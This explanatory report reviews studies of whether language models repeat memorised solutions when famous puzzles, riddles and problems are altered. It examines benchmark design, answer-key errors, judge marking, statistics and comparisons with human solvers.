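A paired test is reliable only if its answer key is correct. For example, the English translation of the car problem has the cars travelling "in opposite directions". This could describe two cars approaching each other, one heading east and the other west, a possibility raised in GPT-4.5's output. The Chinese original is unambiguous on this point because its wording means that the cars drive away from each other. Yan and colleagues also tried an English version which says that the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west. o1 still failed, so the ambiguity didn't explain its error in this case.

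Other test sets contain more doubtful items, including some of the 149 variants that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote for *PHANTOM RECALL* (October 2025). In one classic puzzle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. In the variant, the day is hot, it is raining heavily, and the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet". The correct answer in the key is that the dog is bald, and "the river is frozen" counts as wrong. Rejecting the frozen river is fair on a hot day, but few readers would call baldness the only reasonable answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recognised the difficulty and rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the choice. The revised question asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

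Another variant describes three ants on the corners of a triangle who "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. Ants that all walk clockwise can't collide, so the correct answer in the key is a collision probability of 0. Models answered 3/4, which is right for the classic problem, where each ant picks its direction at random. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This is a template answer by definition, but it is also a sensible reading, because the original wording makes little sense when the direction has already been decided.

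The scores on these variants cover eleven models, six of them commercial. The commercial models date from October 2024 to May 2025.

- The three that the study classes as thinking models did best: OpenAI's o3 got 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%.
- The other three commercial models were Gemini 2.5 Flash with 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 46.3% and GPT-4o with 29.5%.
- The small open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

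A small Qwen model beat GPT-4o by 20 points, which is odd because a model of the same family and size finished last in RoR-Bench. The marking may be part of the reason. Three people marked the commercial models' answers, while a model judge marked the open models' answers. The judge's marks matched human marks on about 96% of the commercial models' answers, but it may be less accurate on the open models' longer, messier ones. Even a 4% error rate would affect about six of the 149 answers, and o3 was only two answers ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

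The 149 variants are also less informative than 149 unrelated puzzles, because a model that misreads one river-crossing variant is likely to misread others. If we treat all the variants as independent, the 95% margin of error for o3 is about 8 points either way. In the worst case, where the model gets either every variant of a puzzle right or every one wrong, there are effectively only 25 observations, one for each original puzzle, and the margin grows to about 19 points.

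Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models are nearly perfect on the unaltered puzzles and do significantly worse than humans on the altered ones, but they don't support either claim with scores. We therefore can't calculate how much worse the models do on the altered puzzles than on the originals, or tell how many people would say that the dog is bald. The results show that models released up to mid-2025 got many of these variants wrong, but not how much of that was due to familiarity with the originals.

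A model judge can also make the same mistake as the model it marks. Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the answer key, but it tended to dispute the altered problem instead of marking the answer, so they had to tell it explicitly not to question the key. A judge that favors the classic problem will accept template answers as correct, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. When the judge and the tested model are prone to the same mistakes, people therefore need to check the marks, especially on answers that match the classic.

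### How many wrong answers are template answers

Accuracy alone can't show whether a wrong answer came from the classic problem. A model that answers "5 hours" to the drifting-boat problem is wrong, but it hasn't repeated the familiar solution. To establish a template rate, researchers have to compare the wrong answers with the classic solutions.

Huang and colleagues did this for all 18 models. Of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard versions, 9 (15%) had the same final answer as the original problem, for a template rate of 3.2%. GPT-4o gave the original answer in 14 of its 169 errors, for a template rate of 5.0%. These rates are low, and much lower than the share of errors that the hand reading linked to the original problem.

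A model can follow the classic problem and still give an answer that differs from the classic one. One original problem asks for all integers *n* that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest such integer, which is 10. In 20 attempts, o1-mini got this right 15 times. In the other five, it solved the new equation correctly but listed all the solutions, 10 and 13, as the original problem required. Checking whether the model gave the original problem's answer would miss this error, because 10 and 13 don't solve the original equation.

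A wrong answer can also match the template answer by coincidence, especially when there are few possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every error looks like a template answer, whatever caused it. Template rates are therefore more informative for problems with many possible answers, such as the boat problem.

Where the answers did match, Huang and colleagues compared the full text of each response with the same model's response to the original problem. The texts differed in every case except one, from the small model Gemma 2 9B, so the models were not reciting a stored solution word for word. In a typical case, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give talks. The original problem asks for the probability that the three were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. The hard version gives the talks an order and asks for the probability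 that the first speaker sat beside the second and the second beside the third. The second speaker must then be in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new condition correctly, reduced it to "all three sit together", and answered 1/12. This looks more like misapplying a method than memorisation in the strict sense of reproducing a text.

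Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the answer. They split each chain of reasoning into steps and sorted the steps by whether the premise and the conclusion were correct. A correct premise with a wrong conclusion is a *deductive failure*, an error in both is a *compounded failure*, and a wrong premise that leads to a correct conclusion is *fortuitous correctness*. The remaining steps are either sound or repeat a clue. They then recorded more specific faults, such as misquoting the puzzle, assuming something it doesn't state, or building on an earlier mistake.

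In the five open models, about half of the steps were sound, and between 25% and 35% were deductive or compounded failures. But GPT-4o assigned these labels, and it agreed with human annotators on only 71% of them on average, while the annotators agreed with one another about 91% of the time. The best and worst models differed by only about five percentage points in their share of sound steps, too little to rank them with such a judge. The study also concludes that recalled solutions are a dominant cause of error, but its categories describe how a step goes wrong without identifying the cause. For example, "assumes something the puzzle doesn't state" would fit both a model that recalls a condition from the classic puzzle and one that invents a new condition.

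Jang and colleagues came closer to a measure of the classic's influence. Their test has 84 altered mathematics problems alongside the 80 puzzles. For each problem they prepared a solution to the classic and a solution to the altered version. They then turned every paragraph of a model's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used these numbers to see which of the two solutions it resembled more. The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the classic's solution:

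contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the classic's solution ÷ all paragraphs

Accuracy hardly changed while this ratio stayed below about 40%, but fell sharply above that. When models with extended thinking answered wrongly, their reasoning moved closer to the classic problem's solution as it went on. So a model may be able to consider the familiar method for a while and still answer correctly, but go wrong if it keeps following it.

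The measure is still crude. Solutions to two puzzles about the same discs and pegs use much the same words, so it is hard to tell which solution a paragraph resembles. A high ratio also can't show that the classic problem caused the error, because a model that has already gone wrong will keep writing about the wrong problem. But the measure does detect cases like the list of all solutions, which a comparison of final answers would miss.

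### Newer models and public questions

The models in these studies have all been superseded, so their scores are current only to mid-2025. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested newer models in March 2026 on 100 trick questions in 20 categories. In one question, a person who needs to return a rental car to an agency across the street asks whether to walk or drive. People usually walk such a short distance, but this person has to drive because the car is what's being returned.

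Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, and got 77.3% without it. GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% with extended thinking and 70.7% without it. GPT-4o and its smaller version, both from 2024, each scored 39.7%, and both got 0% on the five questions like the one about the rental car. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so a score of 0% means that something consistently pulled the models towards the wrong option.

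Tang didn't include matching questions in which the short distance does make walking the right choice, so this isn't a paired test and there is no gap to calculate. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people, but no people took the test. Three of the questions were never solved by any model, and without human answers we can't tell whether these reflect a shared weakness or a mistake in the answer key.

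The number of runs is also unclear. According to the text, each model answered every question ten times, but the tables list 300 answers per model, or three per question. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had a reported *consistency* of 74%, meaning the share of questions it got right in every run. Three runs would make a model look much steadier than ten, because a model that gets a question right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of doing so three times in a row but only an 11% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

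Shortcut learning fits the errors on Tang's questions better than memorisation of a particular text, which is unlikely because most of the questions have no famous original with a standard answer. For example, walking is good advice in nearly every text that mentions a short distance, but not when the car itself has to be moved.

The 31-point improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 could come from more careful reading or from having seen more of these questions in training. Tang drew the categories partly from online collections of AI failures and from a similar car wash question that had already spread widely. RoR-Bench has been available for download since April 2025, so later models may have learned its altered problems as well as the originals.

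A paired test includes the classic problem as well as the altered one, so it can sometimes reveal when a model has learned to distrust anything resembling a famous puzzle. Such a model may start to get the original wrong, and the gap between its scores on the two versions then shrinks partly because its score on the classics has fallen. A stronger check is to write new alterations after a model's release and compare its results on them with its results on the published set. If it does well only on the published set, it has probably learned those particular questions.

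Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, included a new alteration of this kind in June 2026. A version of the Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer had been on GitHub since 2024, but theirs tells another story. Behind three doors are a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep that a billionaire wants back. The player wants the golden sheep. The host can't tell the two sheep apart, and opens at random one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep. It turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three possibilities, each with a starting probability of 1/3:

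- The player chose the golden sheep. The host had to open the door with the ordinary sheep, so this case keeps its full 1/3.
- The player chose the ordinary sheep. The host would then have revealed the golden one, so this case drops out.
- The player chose the car. The host picked one of two sheep at random and showed the ordinary one half the time, which leaves 1/6.

The chance that the player already has the golden sheep is therefore 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3, so staying is better. Avena and colleagues gave this problem to eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, each with and without a chain of reasoning. Several answered "switch", the correct answer to the classic problem.

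This result shows that models still gave template answers in 2026, even on one of the most discussed puzzles, but a single question can't show how common such answers are. The question also differs from the classic in much more than one fact. The models had to recognise the Monty Hall problem in a story about a lost sheep, so their errors could come from the new setting as well as from the reversed answer.

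## Experiments that keep the logic and change the wording

The golden-sheep question differs from the Monty Hall problem in both its story and its answer, so it can't show which of the two caused the models' errors. Tests such as RoR-Bench keep the story and change one fact. A model that solves the original but fails the altered version may have repeated the familiar solution, or it may be unable to solve the altered problem in any wording. For example, a model that can't work out the speed of a drifting boat will get the boat exercise wrong however it is worded.

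A reworded control moves the altered problem to an unfamiliar setting, which helps to show why a model failed. If the model fails there too, it probably lacks the ability, or the problem is faulty. If it succeeds, it had the ability, and the resemblance to the classic problem caused the original failure.

### Famous puzzles made trivial and then retold

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, in a test called Unpuzzles. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each by hand, changing as little as possible to make the answer obvious.

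In one classic puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because two of the counts would both have to reach zero, making them equal. Each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by 0 or 3, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3, so no two counts can become equal.

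The trivialised version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a different yellow one, and after 15 such meetings the whole island is maroon. In the retelling, 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans change allegiance in the same way.

Four people marked the answers of ten models to the 97 pairs. The table gives the results in percent or percentage points.

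| Model | Extended thinking | Classics | Trivialised versions | Paired gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| o1 | Yes | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
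| GPT-4o | No | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |

Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the hard originals. (The paper's prose gives smaller gaps for o3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro and in one sentence reverses their direction, so the gaps here come from its table of scores.) The edits made the problems easier, so added difficulty can't explain the drop. The models with extended thinking did best, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the easy versions of at least 32% of the classics it had solved. The newest of the ten models, o3, dates from April 2025, so the scores don't directly measure how current models perform.

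The gaps are probably larger than they would be for a random set of trivialised puzzles, because the editors were told to check that large models still gave the original solution to the edited puzzle, and to try another edit if they didn't. The set therefore consists of puzzles that at least one model had already got wrong.

For the reworded control, Malek and colleagues used 64 of the trivialised puzzles whose answer was a number or one of a few categories. Nine models answered all three versions. These are their scores in percent, with the gain in percentage points.

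| Model | Classics | Trivialised | Retold | Gain from retelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

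All nine models did better when the trivial puzzles were retold so that they no longer resembled the classics. GPT-4o lost 25 points when the puzzles were made trivial and regained 19 when they were retold, so most of its loss seems to come from their resemblance to the classics. o1 lost 27 points and regained only 9. It still failed 41% of the retold puzzles, although they were meant to be obvious.

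The result for o3 shows why the retold version is a better baseline than the classic. o3 scores almost the same on the trivial and classic versions of these 64 puzzles (its paired gap is slightly negative), but the familiar wording could still be hurting it, because a trivial puzzle should be much easier than the original. The five-point gain from retelling hints at this, though it amounts to only about three puzzles.

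### How far to trust the gain

The scores in the two tables can't come from the same marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about six of the 97 classics in the first table but about 18 of the 64 puzzles in the second. Malek and colleagues chose those 64 so that a program could check the answers, and the lower scores may reflect stricter marking or a new set of answers. Comparisons within the second table are still fair if the program treated all three versions alike.

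A more serious problem is that Malek and colleagues kept a trivialised puzzle only if a model failed it, but kept a retelling only if a model solved it. They had o1 or a Gemini Flash model rewrite each trivialised puzzle, then tested the same model on the new version. People checked the results and edited some of them. If a trivialised puzzle confused models merely because its wording was clumsy, it could enter the set, but its retelling would be kept only if the wording had improved, so part of the gain could come from clearer writing.

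The filter should favour o1 and Gemini Flash the most, since they picked the retellings. GPT-4o didn't help pick them and still gained more than any other model, so the filter is unlikely to explain everything. GPT-4o's 19-point gain is also just outside the 95% margin of about 17 points for the difference between two independent scores on 64 puzzles. o1's gain of nine points, or about six puzzles, is well inside that margin. All nine models improved, which is better evidence than any one of the smaller gains, although a few unusually clear retellings would have raised all nine scores.

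The reworded control also can't separate memorisation from all other shortcuts. The retold puzzles are still short stories that end with a question, and that format may lead a model to treat them as harder than they are. This could explain some of the retold puzzles that o1 missed, while arithmetic slips and faulty items could explain others.

### What o1's wrong answers contain

o1 missed 39 of the 97 trivialised puzzles. Malek and colleagues read its solutions and looked for material that belonged to the original puzzle:

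- In 22 of the wrong answers, the solution was nearly identical to the classic one.
- Another 10 contained some trace of the classic, such as an assumption or a step of reasoning.
- The remaining 7 showed no trace of it.

The template therefore accounts for 56% of o1's errors if we count only the near-copies. One of them concerns Linda, a character in a famous experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared about social justice as a student. People tend to judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be true, because everyone who is both is also a bank teller.

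The trivialised version adds that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. The description already states the second as fact. o1 recognised the "Linda problem" and listed the two options from the classic problem instead of those in the question. It explained why a combination can't be more probable than one of its parts, although neither option in the question was a combination, and answered that she is a bank teller.

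The other 17 errors are harder to explain. A solution that borrows one step from the classic may have gone wrong at that step or somewhere else. The seven with no trace of the classic could be ordinary mistakes, or the answer key could be disputable. Some could even be copied from a different puzzle, since Malek and colleagues also describe o1 copying the solution to an unrelated puzzle that happened to involve socks.

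Correct answers can contain such traces too, and six of o1's did. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 set up the remainder argument from the classic version, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the answer was yes. But ruling out one obstacle doesn't prove that all the chameleons can become maroon. Its answer never mentioned that the purple and yellow ones could pair off and turn maroon.

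Near-copies made up 40% of GPT-4o's errors (31 of 78) and 28% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (14 of 50). Measured against all 97 answers, o1's template rate was 23%. Huang and colleagues found a rate of 3% for the related model o1-mini on altered competition problems. We should expect a higher rate on Unpuzzles because its classics are far more famous and the editors selected for template answers.

### Zebra puzzles in disguise

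In Unpuzzles, familiar text misleads models because the answer has changed. If the answer stays the same, a memorised solution should help, and removing the familiar words should remove that advantage. Beyer and Reed (2025) tested this in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* with Mystery-Zebra, a benchmark that contains disguised versions of two puzzles found all over the Internet.

In the Einstein puzzle, the solver works out the colour of each of five houses in a row, and the nationality, drink, cigar and pet of its owner, from clues such as "The Dane drinks Tea". The Zebra puzzle is similar. Beyer and Reed changed the wording of the clues but kept the chain of deductions the same. They translated the clues into symbols, so that the clue about the Dane became *A = B*, and then replaced the symbols with new words. In some versions they replaced one to five whole categories, for example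 drinks with hobbies. In others they kept the categories and changed the entries, for example yellow to azure.

They counted how many of the 25 cells in the solution each model filled correctly. Someone who ignored the clues would get 20% on average. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly, but scored close to 20% when all five categories or all the entries were new. DeepSeek-R1, the only model with extended thinking, still did well with two categories replaced but became erratic when more were replaced. On the Zebra puzzle, no other model did significantly better than chance once more than two categories had changed.

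This is strong evidence for memorisation in particular. A disguised puzzle has the same form as the original, with houses in a row and clues about neighbours, so a general method for solving such grids would still work. Yet the models no longer got the right answer when the nouns changed. In the partly disguised puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 filled the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. A solver who works from the clues has to use the rows together, so reasoning alone seems unlikely to produce that pattern.

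Awkward phrasing doesn't explain the collapse. Beyer and Reed tested a version that kept the original people, drinks and pets but used the same uniform phrasing as the disguised ones. Most models did better on this version of the Zebra puzzle than on the text from the Internet, and GPT-4o mini reached 97%. The experiment's main weakness is that it used only two original puzzles and three disguised versions for each kind of change. One of DeepSeek-R1's better averages came from a single good run.

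Rewording thus had opposite effects in the two studies. Some models could solve the trivialised puzzles but were hindered by the familiar text. On the five-by-five grids, the familiar text made models look better at solving the puzzle than they were. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the study, filled only 34% of the cells correctly on newly generated grids of that size.

### Changed rules and changed numbers

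In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did well and changed a convention behind each one. Chess games began with the knights and bishops swapped, and a language otherwise identical to Python numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. Addition moved from base 10 to base 8, 9, 11 or 16. The procedure for adding is the same in every base, but 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9, where 7 + 2 carries into the next column.

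Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, to test whether the model treats 8 as the highest digit. A model that passes this check but still answers 89 has understood the instruction but not applied it to the sum.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, all since superseded. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the new rules, so they had some general ability, but they did consistently worse than under the usual ones. They may have memorised particular sums, or they may have learned a procedure tied to base 10, which is closer to a shortcut. Rare conventions may also be inherently harder, although Wu and colleagues chose bases near 10 to limit this.

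Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed even less, varying only the two numbers in their Alice in Wonderland problem. A girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, since Alice is also his sister. They kept both numbers at 7 or below and asked each version of the problem at least 30 times. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Averaged over four versions of the problem, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Many other models of the time scored close to zero.

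The controls in this study separately test the skills that the problem requires. Each control keeps the opening sentence but changes the question to how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Models that failed the original did well on all three controls, and the large swings mostly disappeared. These models could therefore parse the numbers, do the sum and count Alice as a girl.

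No well-known solution explains why one pair of small numbers should be so much harder than another. The swings show that success depended on surface details, but not which details or why. Reasoning models did better but were still unstable. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, with large swings when the numbers in the problem changed. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. Nezhurina and colleagues note that leaked test questions could have helped them, and say the main limitation of their study is its small variety of problems.

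### Training a model on known puzzles

Researchers can only guess which puzzles a commercial model saw in training, but they know which ones they used if they train a model themselves. Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on examples generated from the Alice template. Its accuracy was close to 0% before this training and close to 100% on most number pairs afterwards. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy collapsed on a version with both Alice and Bob, which needs nearly the same reasoning.

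Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, although the researchers hadn't trained it. It came out in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public. It solved that problem and the Bob version almost perfectly but did poorly on the version with both children, which nobody had published by then. The match with the trained Llama model suggests that the Alice problem had entered Claude's training data. The match doesn't prove this, because the unpublished version may have been harder for some other reason.

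Logic puzzles about knights and knaves suit this kind of experiment because a program can generate and alter as many as needed. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights", then Ann must be the knight and Ben the knave. If Ben instead says "Exactly one of us is a knight", the roles are reversed. A model that repeats the first puzzle's answer from training will get the second wrong, while one that checks the statements can solve both.

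Xie and colleagues studied memorisation with such puzzles in 2024. Beyer and Reed report in their survey that performance broke down when the puzzles differed from those in the training data. Studies like this can show that a model trained on known puzzles gives wrong answers when the puzzles change slightly, but not how often this happened in the training of a commercial model, where a famous puzzle is a tiny part of the text.

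### Looking for recall inside the model

All the evidence so far comes from answers and written reasoning. Researchers could look for recall and reasoning directly if the two differed in a model's internal state. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report such a difference in four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

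A model represents its input at each layer as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hong and colleagues recorded this point just before the model began its answer. They did so for questions that call for reasoning, such as school mathematics, and for questions that call for memory, such as the capital of a country. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

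direction = average point for reasoning questions − average point for memory questions

The two kinds of question separated along this direction in both English and Chinese. Questions that GPT-4o had rated as needing more reasoning also lay further along it.

To test whether the direction affects the answers, the researchers pushed each model's internal state along it while the model answered questions. A push towards reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 49.0% to 53.1%, and Gemma 2 9B's on a harder set of reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%. Other gains were small, such as 0.9 points for Mistral 7B on the same harder set. The researchers chose the direction of the push for each type of question and tuned its strength beforehand, so the model didn't have to select the mode itself.

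In one experiment, Hong and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, and on GSM-Symbolic, which contains versions of 100 of those questions with changed numbers and other details. When they pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on the changed questions than on the published ones. A mild push slightly raised accuracy on the published ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that GSM8K was in the models' training data and that the models were relying partly on memorized material. But the original method still works in GSM-Symbolic, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the familiar method is wrong.

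In another check, they selected 184 questions that the model had got wrong and whose position along the direction didn't match their type. After a corrective push, accuracy rose from 0 to 21%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every answer was wrong at the start, so any disturbance that changed some answers could only raise the score.

The direction may also reflect the subject of a question more than the way a model answers it. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) examined this in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction in the model's internal state sorted 99.75% of them correctly, but a simple classifier given only the words in each question sorted 96%. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, so a direction that separates them may have nothing to do with reasoning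 or recall.

Nabi then compared the model with a published version that had been trained further on mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for good answers. The two kinds of question were still easy to separate, but the direction that separated them had turned by about 63 degrees on average. Researchers who find the direction in one version of a model therefore can't assume that it means the same in the next. This single-author preprint studied one small model, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the larger study.

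The main limitation of both studies as evidence about template answers is their choice of questions. Their memory questions ask mostly for facts, and recalling that Paris is the capital of France may be quite unlike recalling how to get a goat across a river. A model that works through the classic puzzle's seven crossings from memory might look as if it were reasoning. A more relevant test would record the model's internal state on a classic problem, its altered version and a retelling, then compare the altered problems that the model gets right with those to which it gives a template answer. This test could be run on any open model with the 64 Unpuzzles triples.

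## Comparisons with human solvers, in words and in pictures

Neither Tang nor Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reported human scores for comparison. In June 2026, Fascendini and colleagues published a study in which they gave models and people the same questions.

### Thirty riddles with the trick removed

One study used 30 riddles from the internet, with a few words changed in each to remove the trick. The original version of one riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. The altered version asks the same question but has him ride out on Monday, the next day.

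Fascendini and colleagues asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each. They requested one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark the replies. They also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University. Each person answered three riddles and three altered versions on paper, with no time limit.

The models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the riddles. Across both kinds of question, the models averaged 67.9% and the people 65.8%, so total scores alone would have shown almost no difference.

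A person who took every question literally would do well on the altered versions and badly on the riddles, without reading any more carefully than a model that always looks for a trick. Better evidence that people adapted to the question is that they used a trick or an unusual interpretation in 63.3% of their answers to riddles but 11.6% of their answers to altered versions. For the models, the figures were 82.7% and 49.7%.

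The table gives each model's accuracy in percent and its paired gap in percentage points. The last column shows how many of the riddles the model could continue almost word for word when given the opening.

| Model | Riddles | Altered versions | Paired gap | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 | 68.7 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 | 6.7 | 43% |
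| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 46.6 | 46.9 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 | 47.6 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4 | 38.0 | 46.4 | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 | 19.7 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 51.5 | 28.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1 | 53.4 | 26.7 | 3% |

The accuracies are estimates from a regression that allows for some riddles being harder than others, which pushes high scores up and low ones down. Without this adjustment, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 34.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 96.0% to 86.0%.

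The models' scores on the altered riddles varied widely around the average of 50.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the original riddles and the worst on the altered versions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, solved far more of the altered versions than Opus did. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the people on both sets, so it is an exception to the claim that people beat models on altered riddles. The other eight models averaged about 46% on the altered versions.

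### Better-known riddles, worse answers to their altered versions

For the last column of the table, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. They chose 40% because, in a pilot, the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and after 60% little remained except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?". They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word. All nine models reached 0.8 on the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears.

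The better a model knew a riddle by this measure, the more likely it was to solve it, with an odds ratio of 1.43. But it was less likely to solve the altered version, with an odds ratio of 0.76. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio is the number by which these odds are multiplied. Here it applies to a rise of one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference, in the matching score:

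- A model that solves a riddle 80% of the time has odds of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Multiplied by 1.43, they become 5.72, or about 85%.
- A model that solves an altered version half the time has odds of 1. Multiplied by 0.76, they become 0.76, or about 43%.

The 95% margins run from 1.10 to 1.84 and from 0.64 to 0.90, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result.

Memorisation predicts the opposite directions, but this is still a correlation, because nobody changed how well a model knew a riddle to see whether its answers changed. Well-known riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. Many have the form "What am I?", and removing the trick from such a riddle can leave a strange question. The altered echo riddle describes something with a mouth, ears and a body that feels the wind, and the expected answer is "a person". To show that memorisation causes the errors, researchers would have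 to train two copies of a model, one with a riddle in its training data and one without, then give both the altered version.

Gemini 3.1 Pro could continue the text of as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved most of the altered versions. A model that has memorized a riddle therefore doesn't always give the old answer when the riddle is changed.

The marking also can't separate memorisation from a habit of looking for twists. Fascendini and colleagues report that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered versions came from using a trick where a literal answer would do. That figure includes any trick, old or new, so it doesn't measure how often the models reused the original solution. A model that said the horse was named Monday would have invented a new trick, but the judge would classify its answer the same way as a repeat of the original solution.

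### Odd questions, generous marking and hidden reasoning

Some of the altered questions are odd. One original riddle gives a warning about a railway crossing, then asks whether you can spell that without any R's. The trick is that "that" means the word *that*, which has no R. The altered version asks, "Can you spell that without any T's?" The answer key gives "no", because the word *that* contains a T. This explanation depends on the trick the researchers meant to remove, yet the key still labels it literal. Someone who takes "that" to mean the warning also answers no, because "out" and "the" contain a T. In another altered question, the solver has to say when Christmas ends. The key gives 25 December, but a reader who counts the twelve days of Christmas would name a date in January.

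Such items could account for some of the wrong answers, but they can't easily explain why most models did so much worse than people, who got 80.5% of the same questions right.

Fascendini and colleagues originally planned to accept one answer per question, but some other answers turned out to be valid, so they also reported results with those counted as correct. Under this more generous marking, people's score rose from 36.7% to 50.5% on the riddles and from 77.4% to 80.5% on the altered versions. All nine models did significantly worse on the altered versions under either marking. However, for the altered cowboy riddle, the generous marking also counts as correct the answer that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday, which keeps the old trick even though the altered riddle no longer needs it. The published percentages imply that about 5 in every 100 answers to altered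 versions used a trick and still counted as right.

A more important flaw for this subject is that the researchers excluded eight human answers because the person already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorised. Most of the people therefore had no familiar answer to fall back on. They also saw riddles and plain questions in one sitting, which may have alerted them that not every question had a trick, whereas the models saw each question alone. There were about ten human answers per question, too few to show which questions people found hard.

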